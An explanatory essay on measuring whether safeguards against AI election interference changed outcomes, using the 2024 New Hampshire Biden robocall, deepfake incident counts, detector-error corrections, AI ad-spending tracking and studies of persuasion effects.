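# Measuring whether mitigations against AI election interference changed outcomes

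## What it means for a mitigation to change an outcome

Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, has made political material cheap to produce, and some people use it to deceive voters. Election officials and researchers worry about fake recordings of candidates, false voting instructions, and influence operations, which are organised, covert efforts to shape public debate or political decisions. AI developers, online platforms and governments have responded with mitigations, meaning any steps intended to reduce AI election interference. These include a model's refusal to carry out a request, account bans, labels, watermarks, takedowns (a platform's removal of accounts or content, or an AI developer's ban on users), advertising rules and public warnings. A group of technology companies promised many of these steps in the AI Elections Accord of 2024. In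 December of that year, Tuquero (2024) counted sixteen American states with laws on AI in elections and campaigns in *'Not the AI election'*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

AI-made political content is a wider category than interference. It includes anything about politics made wholly or partly with generative AI, whether or not it is deceptive, and candidates now openly produce much of it. Brumfiel (2026), in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere*, reported that many candidates in the US midterms were using AI to make themselves look better and their opponents look worse, and that it was unclear whether this would bring out voters.

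Companies typically announce that they found a covert campaign and neutralised it by banning the accounts behind it. Even if this is accurate, the ban changed the election only if, without it, the operators would have carried on and no other company would have stopped them. Voters, rather than bots or foreigners, would also have had to see the material, and enough of them would have had to believe it and act on it to alter the count or damage trust in it. The ban may have been worthwhile for other reasons even if it did not change the election.

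### The chain from production to result

These conditions form a chain, and each kind of mitigation acts at a particular link.

| Link | What happens | Mitigations that act there |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Someone makes the content with an AI tool | A model's refusal; a developer's ban on a user |
| Posting | Someone publishes it, sends it or buys an advertisement | Advertising rules; a platform's ban on an account; a phone company's block on a caller |
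| Exposure | A person actually sees or hears it | Takedown of content already online |
| Belief | That person changes their mind about something | Labels, fact-checks, public warnings |
| Vote | The person votes differently or stays at home | Warnings that carry correct voting information |
| Result or trust | Enough votes change to alter who wins, or people lose confidence in the election | Almost nothing directly; officials can explain and defend the count |

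A developer embeds a watermark when the content is generated, but the watermark affects a voter only if a platform detects it and displays a label that the voter notices. Fines and prosecutions usually come after the vote, so they can only discourage interference in later elections.

Trust can also suffer without any fake, when a politician dismisses a real recording or photograph as AI-generated. In 2024 Donald Trump falsely described a crowd of Kamala Harris's supporters as AI-generated, one of several such episodes that Tuquero collected. No refusal or takedown could have prevented that, and prominent warnings about deepfakes might make such excuses easier to believe.

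### Activity, reach and outcome

Claims about mitigations can concern activity, reach, or outcome. Activity is what the company did, such as banning accounts or refusing requests. Reach is the exposure those actions prevented. Outcome is what the mitigation is meant to protect, which may be beliefs, turnout, votes, the election result, or trust in the election. Companies can count activity from their own logs. Measuring reach requires estimating how many people would have seen the removed content, and measuring outcome also requires estimating what those people would have done.

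The number of requests that AI image tools refused in 2024 says little about how much deceptive content reached people. Both Meta and OpenAI said their tools had rejected hundreds of thousands of requests for images of Trump, Harris, Joe Biden and the vice-presidential candidates. Nobody outside the companies can tell how many of those requests came from people who wanted to deceive, how many were jokes or repeated attempts by one user, or how many users went to another tool. PolitiFact's reporters also found that Meta's image generator readily made pictures to fit the false story that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets.

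Reach is just as poor a guide to outcomes. Suppose a company bans 50 accounts in each of two campaigns, and each campaign would otherwise have published 1,000 more posts. Campaign A averaged 20 views a post, so its ban prevented 20,000 views. Campaign B averaged 20,000 views a post, so its ban prevented 20 million. But campaign A was telling residents of one town the wrong polling date, and one view in a hundred would have caused someone to lose their vote, for a total of 200 votes. Campaign B was posting slogans to people who already agreed with them, and one view in a million would have changed a vote, for a total of 20. The two bans removed the same number of accounts, and campaign B's ban prevented 1,000 times as many views, but campaign A's ban protected ten times as many votes.

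Experts also mix up these levels. After a 2024 campaign in which little AI deception had surfaced, Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, told PolitiFact that he thought detection, public awareness and outright bans had "all mattered". He may be right, but Paul Barrett of New York University told the same reporter that generative AI had turned out to be unnecessary for misleading voters. If so, little AI deception would have surfaced even without the safeguards.

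### The counterfactual

Choosing between those readings takes a comparison with a counterfactual: what would have happened in the same election without the mitigation. Let Y stand for one outcome, say the number of people who voted. Then

effect = Y(with) − Y(without)

where Y(with) is turnout with the mitigation in place, and Y(without) is turnout in the same election, with the same candidates, the same weather and the same hostile campaign, had nobody applied the mitigation. An election happens once, so only one of the two quantities is ever observed.

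Suppose officials in a hypothetical state warn the public about a fake message, and 500,000 people then vote. If 498,000 would have voted without the warning, it protected 2,000 votes. If 500,000 would have voted anyway, it did not change turnout. If 501,000 would have voted, the warning itself deterred 1,000 people from voting. The election-night count is the same in all three cases, so it cannot show which one occurred. Every evaluation method therefore needs a substitute for the turnout that would have occurred without the warning, whether from an earlier election, a neighbouring state, or a randomly chosen group that did not receive the mitigation.

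"Without" means without this particular mitigation, while everyone else's safeguards stay in place. If a second platform would have caught the same operators a day later, or if the operators moved to a new tool the day after the ban (researchers call this displacement), Y(without) is close to Y(with) and the effect is small. The effect of a mitigation also differs from the effect of the interference. To measure the effect of a fake message, one compares the election with one in which nobody sent it, whereas to measure the effect of the warning, one compares it with an election in which the message went out and officials gave no warning. Side effects aside, a mitigation cannot protect more votes than the interference would have moved, so evidence that a campaign was weak also limits how much stopping it can have achieved.

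### The New Hampshire robocall

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire Democrats received an automated phone call in a voice that sounded like President Biden's. It urged them to skip the state's presidential primary and save their vote for November, although voters can vote in both. Investigators later collected sworn statements and documents from most of those involved, so we can follow the call along the chain in unusual detail.

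Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and emailed it to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician, on the morning of Saturday 20 January. Emails cited in the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, show that the magician sent back two versions little more than an hour later, made with software from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. Kramer paid $150 for the recording, which the magician said took 20 minutes and cost $1 to make.

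Kramer gave a calling firm the audio, a list of likely Democratic voters, and a false caller ID. The caller ID number belonged to the household of a former state party chair who was running a campaign to write in Biden's name on the ballot. On Sunday evening, two days before the primary, the firm placed 9,581 calls, the last at 7:12 p.m., according to company records. Before those records surfaced, the New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) could offer only a call-monitoring service's estimate of between 5,000 and 25,000 calls.

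The figure of 9,581 counts calls placed to both live lines and answering machines, and the FCC did not establish how many people listened. There is little evidence about whether recipients believed the call. The former party chair began getting phone calls at about 6:17 p.m., and one woman explained that she had received a call from President Biden. The three voters who later sued Kramer all realised the call was fake and voted, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), but people who join a lawsuit about voting rights are unlikely to be typical of those who picked up the phone.

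In *Testimony of David Scanlan, New Hampshire Secretary of State* (2024), Scanlan told a US Senate subcommittee that it was "hard to know if any voters declined to vote" because of the call. He added that turnout set a record for a Democratic primary in which an incumbent president was seeking a second term. This suggests that any loss was small, but turnout could still have been a few hundred votes higher without the call.

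Only the last link, whether the calls changed who won, has something close to an answer. Biden won with 64 per cent to Dean Phillips's 20 per cent, according to Citizens Count's *2024 NH Presidential Primary*. Marianne Williamson took 4 per cent, or 4,938 votes according to NECN's *Here's who voters wrote in during the NH primary* (2024). These figures imply about 120,000 ballots and a Biden lead of around 50,000, roughly five times the number of calls. The calls therefore did not decide who won, even if every one of them kept a Phillips supporter at home.

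Mitigations did not prevent the calls. ElevenLabs's software made the recording, the phone network carried the calls, and they were over by the time officials understood what was happening. The Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Governor then put out a common message that the call was AI-generated and illegal, and state and national media reported it. The warning may have saved some votes, or it may equally have reached mostly people who had never received the call or had already seen through it.

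Everything else came after the primary. On 6 February the FCC ordered Lingo Telecom, which had put the calls onto the network, to stop carrying unlawful robocalls. Two days later the FCC confirmed that existing limits on artificial voices in phone calls cover AI-generated ones. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million. In September the FCC fined Kramer $6 million, or $2,000 for each of 3,000 calls its staff had verified. It had to show that Kramer intended to defraud or cause harm, but not that any voter had relied on the message.

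In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer on eleven felony counts of voter suppression and eleven counts of impersonating a candidate (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). The defence had argued that the suppression law did not apply because the primary was a straw poll the national party had not approved, and that Biden was not a declared candidate in it. Kramer never appeared in the civil case, and in November 2025 a federal judge entered a default judgment against him, awarded the three voters $7,500 each and barred him from repeating the conduct nationwide. The voters won because the law forbids attempts to interfere with voting. Kramer has said he will pay neither the damages nor the fine (Insurance Journal, 2025).

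Whether this deterred anyone is again a counterfactual question. Tuquero observed that the robocall stood out partly because nobody repeated it during the 2024 campaign. Fear of a $6 million fine would explain that, and so would a lack of interest in copying a stunt that the press exposed within a day.

### What researchers had measured by 2024

The gaps in the New Hampshire record are typical of the field. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harms of generative AI to the information environment. (Ben Nimmo investigates abuse of OpenAI's models for the company, and contributed in a personal capacity.) Over a third of these raised the fear that AI would undermine democratic decision-making. Nine claimed to measure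 any impact, and all nine were one-off laboratory experiments on a narrow range of topics and media. They tested whether people could tell AI content from human work, how far people trusted their own ability to do so, or whether AI content affected their memory. These experiments are evidence about the belief link at most, not about votes.

Lai and colleagues argue that an experiment treats one piece of content as the main cause of a belief, while real voters have prior opinions, many sources and repeated exposure. They do not dismiss experiments, but they want observational data from real settings alongside them. They drew on a workshop with sixteen participants to identify four questions that any such study has to answer.

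Lai and colleagues ask whether researchers can reliably tell that the content is AI-made. Detectors vary in reliability, and watermarks are easy to remove or fake, but in the New Hampshire robocall case the man who made the recording said it was AI-made. Lai and colleagues also ask about the baseline, the state of affairs before the change. Earlier New Hampshire primaries are a weak guide to normal turnout for this one, because Biden was not on the ballot and the national party had stripped the state of its traditional early place in the calendar. Another question is whether the system under study is controlled, like a hospital or a court that keeps records, or sprawling, like a democracy. Finally, they ask what else influences the system and how the study will account for it. In New Hampshire, those influences would include the write-in campaign, the quarrel with the national party, and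 the press coverage of the robocall itself.

One recommendation is to study narrow questions, such as voter suppression. Researchers can ask people whether they planned to vote, what information they relied on and whether it misled them. The harm is then the number of people who would have voted if they had had accurate information. A similar question arose before generative AI, when voters complained of calls that gave them false information about polling places in Canada's 2011 federal election. *Does Misinformation Demobilize the Electorate?* (Cornwall and Kessler, 2012) looked for the effect on turnout by comparing polling stations within the same constituencies. Proving an effect on a particular result was harder. Claimants asked a court to annul results, but they could not establish all three steps of the legal test, and the results stood (Centre for Constitutional Studies, *Robocalls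 Raise Concern over Charter Right to Vote*, 2013).

New Hampshire had better data than Canada. The calling firm's records list the numbers it dialled, and official voting records show who cast a ballot, so a researcher with access to both could compare turnout among the people it called with turnout among similar Democrats it did not call. The fines and lawsuits never required that comparison. It would also measure only the damage done by the call, not the effect of the officials' warning, which went out to the whole state at once and left no unwarned group of New Hampshire voters for comparison.

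## Counting AI-made political content

The New Hampshire robocall was easy to notice because it went to thousands of people in one evening. Fakes that circulate in private chat groups, or that look real enough that nobody questions them, are rarely recorded. Any count of AI-made political content in an election therefore depends on who looked, where they looked and what they chose to count. A low count may mean that few people tried to make such content, that safeguards worked, or that the counters missed most of it.

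Researchers have compiled lists of known incidents, with a headline count of 78. Meta has reported that AI accounted for under 1% of the falsehoods that fact-checkers rated on its platforms. An American university project that tracks AI use in political advertisements has reported a headline figure of more than $137 million. These figures do not conflict, because each describes different content.

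### Lists of known incidents

WIRED kept a list of known AI uses in elections around the world in 2024. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 entries for the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They sorted the entries by whether the maker meant to deceive, and found no such intent in 39 of them. Of the 22 entries that involved campaigning, 19 were apparently attempts to improve campaign material. One California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages at meet-and-greets, and a clone of his voice read them out. Of the 39 deceptive entries, four were financial scams that used politicians' faces, and the other 35 were deceptive political communication.

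Sorting by intent does not separate harmful content from harmless content. Kapoor and Narayanan classed a chatbot's wrong answer to a voter's question as non-deceptive because nobody meant to mislead, but a voter given the wrong polling date would still be misinformed. They also classed parody as non-deceptive, though people may share it without its label. One Donald Trump post suggesting that Taylor Swift's fans supported him mixed real photographs of a supporter with AI-generated pictures, some of them labeled "satire". Anyone counting such content has to decide whether the post is one incident or several, and whether it is a joke or a deception.

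Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated what each of the 39 deceptive items would have cost to make without AI, by hiring a photo editor, a video editor or a voice actor. They put every item at no more than a few hundred dollars. A human impersonator could have recorded the New Hampshire robocall, for example, because its script was fixed. If the estimates are right, people refused by an AI tool could still have made any of these items with modest trouble and expense. But the estimates are for single items, and do not cover operations that need thousands of different messages or accounts that hold conversations, where AI saves the most labour. The list probably includes few such operations, because they consist mostly of text, which journalists find harder to identify as AI-made than a cloned voice.

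Lists can also include things that AI didn't make. Kapoor and Narayanan found that one of WIRED's entries was a video with a hired stage actor. During the 2024 British general election, people online claimed a candidate did not exist because his profile picture looked AI-edited, and he received abuse as a result. A list built from public suspicion would have wrongly included him.

By May 2024, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, had found signs of AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023, according to the technology news site TechInformed. That is 17%, but each affected election counts once, whether it had one fake audio clip or hundreds.

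For that summer's elections, CETaS counted individual items that went viral. It confirmed 16 cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. The IET, an engineering institution, reported the research on its website in *Researchers find no evidence that AI generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). The US presidential election produced far more. *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024), a review of the CETaS research by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes CETaS as describing the American volumes as "far higher" than in earlier elections but still fairly moderate. The examples included bot farms that imitated American voters, according to the news site DIGIT.

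CETaS gave two reasons for thinking that none of this decided an election. Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that there was little misleading AI content compared with other misleading content, such as false statements by politicians and influencers. He added that the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them, so the fakes hardened partisan divisions rather than winning over undecided voters. Counting content cannot test this second reason, which is about persuasion. The first depends on the accuracy of the count, and for the UK election CETaS worked by monitoring published material. Such material may have gaps because, according to Stockwell, fewer fact-checkers and election security officials watch local contests.

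The wording of the finding also changed between audiences. Stockwell told the committee that CETaS had found "no conclusive evidence" of a meaningful effect on results, which the method can support. The public notice about the summer elections stated without qualification that AI-generated disinformation had not meaningfully affected them, which the method can't support.

To measure how much AI added to ordinary deception, researchers need to record "cheap fakes" in the same way as AI cases. Cheap fakes are media that people fake or misleadingly edit without AI. Daniel Schiff and his colleagues at Purdue University include some in their Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, alongside AI-made images and video, and code each entry for features such as its subject and apparent purpose. Kapoor and Narayanan used other collections for the comparison. In the 2024 US election, the News Literacy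 Project, which documents misinformation, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were more than 20 times as common as AI-generated content.

### Estimating how many incidents the lists missed

Kapoor and Narayanan were surprised that WIRED had found so few cases. They suggested that either AI deepfakes were a smaller problem than people had feared or the database was missing many entries. The German Marshall Fund, a policy institute, had a list of 133 cases, though it began collecting in September 2023. The overlap between two such lists can help show how many cases both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch more and see how many are marked.

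Take an invented election in which a newspaper lists 80 incidents, a university lists 60, and 20 incidents appear on both lists. The newspaper has found 20 of the university's 60, or one in three. If the university's 60 are a fair sample of everything that happened, the newspaper has found one in three of all incidents, and its 80 imply a total of about 240:

total ≈ (80 × 60) / 20 = 240

The two lists together hold 120 different incidents, so about half of the estimated total is on neither list. So few incidents appear on both lists that, allowing only for chance, the total could be anywhere from roughly 170 to 300.

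The method assumes that an incident's presence on one list does not make it more likely to appear on the other. If both compilers rely on the same news coverage, that assumption fails and the estimate is too low. Suppose 1,000 incidents occurred and journalists reported 240 of them. Two compilers who each picked at random from the press reports would share about 20 entries, and the formula would again return 240, missing the 760 unreported incidents. If both compilers also preferred the most prominent stories, they might share 40 entries, and the estimate would fall to 120.

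Estimates can also be too high. A list of English-language incidents and a list of Spanish-language ones might share only five entries, which would imply a total of 960. Compilers also inflate the estimate when they describe the same video differently and so fail to match the two entries.

A researcher applying the method to 2024 would have to drop the German Marshall Fund's entries from before the period WIRED covered, then match the rest one by one. If all 78 of WIRED's incidents appeared among, say, 120 remaining entries, the estimate would be 120. If only 39 did, it would be 240. But both lists probably depend heavily on press reports, so either figure would be closer to a minimum than a best estimate. A news-based list would pair better with records from other sources, such as complaints to a voter hotline or a platform's log of the accounts it removed.

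### Meta's 1% figure

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, said in December 2024 that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms around that year's major elections. Unlike an incident list, this figure gives AI content as a share of a total. It comes from fact-checking that was already running on services with billions of users, and it is good evidence that AI did not dominate the falsehoods fact-checkers reviewed.

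But fact-checkers saw only part of what circulated. They could not rate a fake that nobody had identified as one, or an encrypted WhatsApp message that nobody forwarded to them. Meta's rules exempted politicians' own posts and advertisements from fact-checking. Fact-checkers also need a factual claim to check, and much AI-made political content contains none. Kapoor and Narayanan write that AI's main role in Indonesia was to soften the image of Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, through likeable cartoon avatars. These cartoons made no factual claim, so they would not have counted towards the 1%, however many voters saw them.

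Meta's other safeguards also affected the figure. When the company closed a network of fake accounts early, fact-checkers had no later posts from that network to rate. The 1% therefore describes the falsehoods that remained after Meta's refusals and takedowns, and it cannot be used to estimate what would have circulated without them.

Misinformation totals include a lot of ordinary text, which lowers AI's share. Loreben Tuquero, who covers AI for PolitiFact, said that most misinformation in 2024 was text-based and that AI was not its main source, according to CNS Maryland's *Experts warn of future campaigns made fake thanks to AI* (2026). This helps explain how AI could make up one in eight manipulated items in one American comparison but fewer than one in a hundred of Meta's fact-checks.

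A share can also fall while the amount of AI content grows. In a hypothetical example, fact-checkers rate 100,000 false posts in one election and find that 800 (0.8%) were made with AI. In the next election they rate 250,000 and find 1,500 (0.6%). Meta published the percentage without the totals, so outsiders cannot tell how many items it represents. They also cannot repeat the calculation for the 2026 midterms, because Meta ended its US fact-checking programme in 2025.

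### Correcting for detector errors

A researcher could estimate prevalence, the share of political posts that are AI-made, by running a random sample of those posts through an AI detector. The estimate would not depend on what fact-checkers choose to rate, and the sample would include posts that nobody had complained about. But detectors make mistakes. Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Experts warn of political campaigns made fake by AI* (2026) describes a study by Gökberk Erol and colleagues in which detectors had moderate to high success rates but flagged some genuine items, and none was fully reliable. Matthew Wright, who leads a deepfake research project at the Rochester Institute of Technology, told the Chronicle that the best commercial tools were only "so-so".

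These mistakes matter most when the thing being counted is rare. Two numbers describe them. Sensitivity is the share of AI-made posts that the detector correctly flags. Specificity is the share of all other posts that it correctly leaves alone. If P is the true prevalence, then the share of posts the detector flags is

flagged = sensitivity × P + (1 − specificity) × (1 − P)

The first term is the AI-made posts it catches and the second is the false alarms. Solving for P gives

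P = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In an invented study, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99 flags 150 of 10,000 posts, or 1.5%. The true prevalence is then

P = (0.015 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.005 / 0.79 = 0.63%

The sample holds about 63 AI-made posts, of which the detector caught 51 and missed 12 or 13. It also wrongly flagged 99 of the more than 9,900 ordinary posts. A researcher who reported the flagged share, 1.5%, would more than double the true figure, even though the detector classifies 99% of ordinary posts correctly.

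Small errors in the specificity change the estimate a lot. If the specificity is 0.985, the estimate is zero, because false alarms alone would account for all 150 flags. If it is 0.995, the estimate is 1.26%. A specificity below 0.985 gives a negative prevalence, which means that chance has distorted the sample or that the detector's measured error rates are wrong.

Measuring specificity precisely enough takes a large test. Suppose the researchers ran the detector on 1,000 posts known to be free of AI, and it wrongly flagged ten. Their best estimate of specificity would be 0.99, with a plausible range of about 0.982 to 0.995. The prevalence of AI posts could then be anywhere from zero to the 1.26% above. A test on 10,000 such posts with 100 false alarms would narrow the prevalence to between roughly 0.4% and 0.9%, before allowing for chance in the main sample. The test posts also have to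 resemble the real ones, because a specificity measured on clean studio photographs may not hold for screenshots that people have cropped, compressed and reposted.

Human reviewers could check all 150 flagged posts and discard the false alarms, if they could recognise them. They would still need to look for the dozen or so AI-made posts among the 9,850 that the detector did not flag. A random check of 500 of those 9,850 would be more likely to find none than one.

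### Tracking political advertisements

Political advertising is easier to count than ordinary posts because sponsors pay for it and commercial firms already record what airs. In May 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University that tracks American political ads, began publishing a running total of spending on ads made or enhanced with AI. Its first figure, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), was at least $19.7 million.

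The project explained its method most fully in September, in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Its researchers find AI-generated ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers, and having their own coders flag any others that look AI-made, which the team then confirms. The count covers broadcast television, internet-connected television and online ads. The spending estimate for each ad comes from AdImpact, an advertising data firm.

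| Published | AI advertisements found so far | Estimated spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million |
| 15 October 2026 (to 11 October) | 220 | over $137 million |

The October figures appeared in *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). The project had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the whole 2024 cycle, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections. The 220 advertisements ran in 34 states. Republican advertisers paid for 81% of them and Democrats for 12%.

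Wesleyan's researchers have repeatedly called their total an undercount. Federal law does not require a disclaimer, and only 27% of the 220 advertisements carried one, so the researchers had to find the rest through news reports or by eye. The rise from 33 advertisements to 164 may partly reflect a wider search. In May the researchers described looking for deepfakes, meaning video of someone doing or saying something that never happened, and in September they added AI visuals in general.

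The comparison with 2024 has a similar weakness. Wesleyan presented the AI count in May 2026 as a new line of analysis, so it probably tracked AI less closely in 2024. Greenwood reports that 30 states required some form of disclaimer by October 2026, which also makes AI easier to find. These problems are too small to explain the gap. If the project had missed 99% of AI advertising in 2024, the true figure would have been about $5 million, and the total for October 2026 would still be 27 times as large. Campaigns were wary of the public's reaction to AI in 2024, as PolitiFact notes, but that reluctance has faded.

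Total advertising spending for the cycle passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). The $137 million spent on advertisements that its researchers had identified as AI-made was about 2% of that total.

The project counts the full cost of airing an advertisement if any part of it is AI-made. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026, Fortune) describes some sponsors using AI for a stock shot such as a handshake and others using it to show an opponent saying things they never said. In the Texas Senate race, an advertisement for the Republican Ken Paxton showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech he never gave. Other clips are harder to classify, such as those PolitiFact examined in which an AI-generated Talarico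 read out social media posts that he really had written. The $137 million therefore measures spending on advertisements that contain AI-made material, and the share spent on deception can't be worked out from it.

*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), published after the election by the journalism site Nieman Lab, gives a final total and cites reporting by Tuquero for the Poynter Institute. It does not identify who did the counting. It says the total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which matches Wesleyan's numbers. Its report that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the advertisements, compared with 81% in Wesleyan's October count, fits less well. For the share to rise that far in the three weeks before the election, Republicans would have had to release about 200 more AI advertisements while nobody else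 released any. More likely, either the 90% is a share of spending, which was already 88% in October, or the final total comes from a different method.

### Text, private messages and views

All of these counts work best on pictures, voices and video, where a viewer may notice something wrong. AI-written text offers few such clues. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, which Greenwood also reported, 83% of political professionals used AI tools for work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier. Some of their uses, such as drafting scripts and fundraising emails, leave no visible trace. If AI-made political content includes anything made partly with AI, most professional campaign material may soon qualify. The 220 advertisements would then be only those where the AI was visible or the sponsor admitted using it.

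Counts of AI-made political content include almost nothing from private channels. The New Hampshire call came to light because recipients complained, but a similar message in a closed chat group would leave no public copy. Wesleyan's tracking does not cover such messages, and incident lists include them only when a recipient passes one to a journalist or fact-checker.

The counts also don't measure how many people saw each item. The robocall is one entry on an incident list, and would still be one entry if it had gone to only ten households. In another invented example, fact-checkers rate 10,000 false posts, of which 50, or 0.5%, are AI-made. If the AI-made posts average 200,000 views each and the rest average 10,000, the AI-made posts drew 10 million of 109.5 million views, or 9%. If the averages were reversed, their share would be about 0.03%. The CETaS counts of viral cases come closer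 to measuring exposure because they leave out fakes that hardly anyone saw, but 16 viral cases could still mean a few hundred thousand views or many millions. Advertising spending is a better guide, since sponsors pay to put a message in front of people, though the same sum buys far fewer viewers in an expensive television market than in a cheap one.

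## Estimating whether the content moved voters

Counts of content and views don't show whether the content changed any votes, because a voter can watch a fake video and still vote as planned. Most researchers who reviewed the 2024 elections concluded that AI had not changed the results. Some meant that nobody had found an effect, and others meant that there was none. The Alan Turing Institute's researchers made both claims.

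Suppose two research teams each compare voters who saw a fake with similar voters who did not, and neither finds a difference in how the groups voted. The first team interviewed 400 people, so chance could have hidden a shift of nearly ten percentage points in either direction. The second had records for 4 million people, so chance could have hidden only about a tenth of a point. If the winner led by two points, only the second team has evidence that any effect was too small to change the winner.

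### The case that people overestimated AI's influence

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that AI mattered much less to the 2024 elections than older problems, such as politicians' willingness to lie. They write that AI-made misinformation can move an election only if AI adds more false content than reliable content, and the false content reaches people, holds their attention and then persuades them.

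Some researchers see limited attention as the main constraint on whether AI content moves voters. Campaigns already swamp voters with messages, and most people get political news from a few sources they trust. Those who consume a lot of misinformation tend to go looking for it, and there was plenty online before generative AI. If these people could already find all they wanted, adding more changes little.

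Simon and Altay draw mostly on research into campaigning. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact in US general elections and found an average effect of zero on candidate choice. Another team showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with very little effect. A third team removed political advertisements from participants' Facebook and Instagram feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout, views of the candidates or belief in the election's legitimacy.

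This is good evidence about advertising, and it makes a large AI effect in 2024 unlikely, but it does not rule out a small one. The eight-month trial changed turnout slightly, and the researchers could detect this only because the trial was so large. Removing every political advertisement removes both sides' messages, so effects on the candidates may have cancelled out.

A fake that appears two days before polling day comes after most opinion polls, so no survey records what voters thought just before and just after it. Simon and Altay themselves acknowledge that AI content could have more influence where few other messages are circulating.

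Lost trust may not show up in election results, because someone can stop believing in the count and still vote as usual. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon argues that AI is unlikely to shape results significantly in the near future but could steadily erode trust in institutions.

Tadepalli (2026) makes a newer version of the sceptical argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* If every campaign and intelligence agency has access to a superhuman persuader, we should see the results, and Tadepalli finds no evidence of them. The strength of this argument depends on how likely we were to notice such results. An operation that won over one voter in a thousand could matter a lot to whoever ran it, but nobody else would be likely to detect it.

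### How many people it takes to see a small effect

In a race where each side has about half the vote, researchers who want to detect a shift of d in vote share need roughly

n = 3.92 / d²

people in each of two groups, one that saw the content and one that did not. The formula assumes the usual standards, a 5% risk of reporting an effect that does not exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. Together these require the true difference to be about 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 + 0.84). With vote shares near half, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5/n). Setting d equal to 2.8 times that and solving for n gives the formula.

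Researchers need 39,200 people in each group to detect a shift of one percentage point, 156,800 to detect half a point, and about 3.9 million to detect a tenth of a point.

Shifts of tenths of a percentage point are realistic to look for, because most voters never see any particular fake. If one voter in ten saw a fake and it moved one in a hundred of those, the shift across the electorate would be a tenth of a point. Researchers who know who saw the fake need 39,200 people in each group to detect its effect. If they can only compare a population where it circulated with one where it didn't, they need 3.9 million in each.

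Surveying the same people before and after they could have seen the fake greatly reduces the sample needed. If their earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.95, detecting a one-point effect takes only about 3,800 people in each group. But the first survey has to happen before the fake comes out, which is hard to arrange when the fake appears without warning in the last week before the election.

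### Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016

The most careful attempt to link exposure to votes in a real election predates generative AI. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) studied accounts that a Russian organisation ran, often posing as Americans, during the 2016 US presidential campaign. YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April and again just before the election, and afterwards asked them how they had voted. The researchers collected the posts of every account those people followed, 1.2 billion in all, and identified the Russian accounts from Twitter's own list.

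They estimated that 32 million Americans had at least one Russian post in their timelines over eight months. But 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of these potential exposures, and 10% of respondents accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign the average respondent's timeline held about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did, so a campaign meant to help Donald Trump mostly reached people who already supported him. (These figures describe what appeared in timelines, because the researchers could not tell which posts people read.)

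Respondents who received more Russian posts did not move towards Trump. Trump's vote was 0.18 points lower than in a simulated election in which nobody received any, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points lower to 0.78 points higher. The researchers then ran equivalence tests to see how large an effect they could rule out. For 17 of 18 measures of people's positions and of how polarised they thought the candidates were, the tests ruled out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. Trump's simulated gain in votes was below 0.7 points in 95% of runs. That is slightly less than his 0.77-point lead in Wisconsin, the largest of his leads in the three states that were Hillary Clinton's easiest path to victory (Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin).

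The 0.2 bound is loose. Field experiments on issue advertising find effects of about 0.01 standard deviations, so the data can't rule out an effect twenty times as large as a typical advertisement's. The bound on votes is tighter than it looks because it applies only to Twitter users, who were about a fifth of American adults. A 0.7-point gain for Trump at Clinton's expense would change the margin among those users by 1.4 points. If Wisconsin was typical, that would change the state's margin by roughly 0.3 points, less than half of Trump's lead there.

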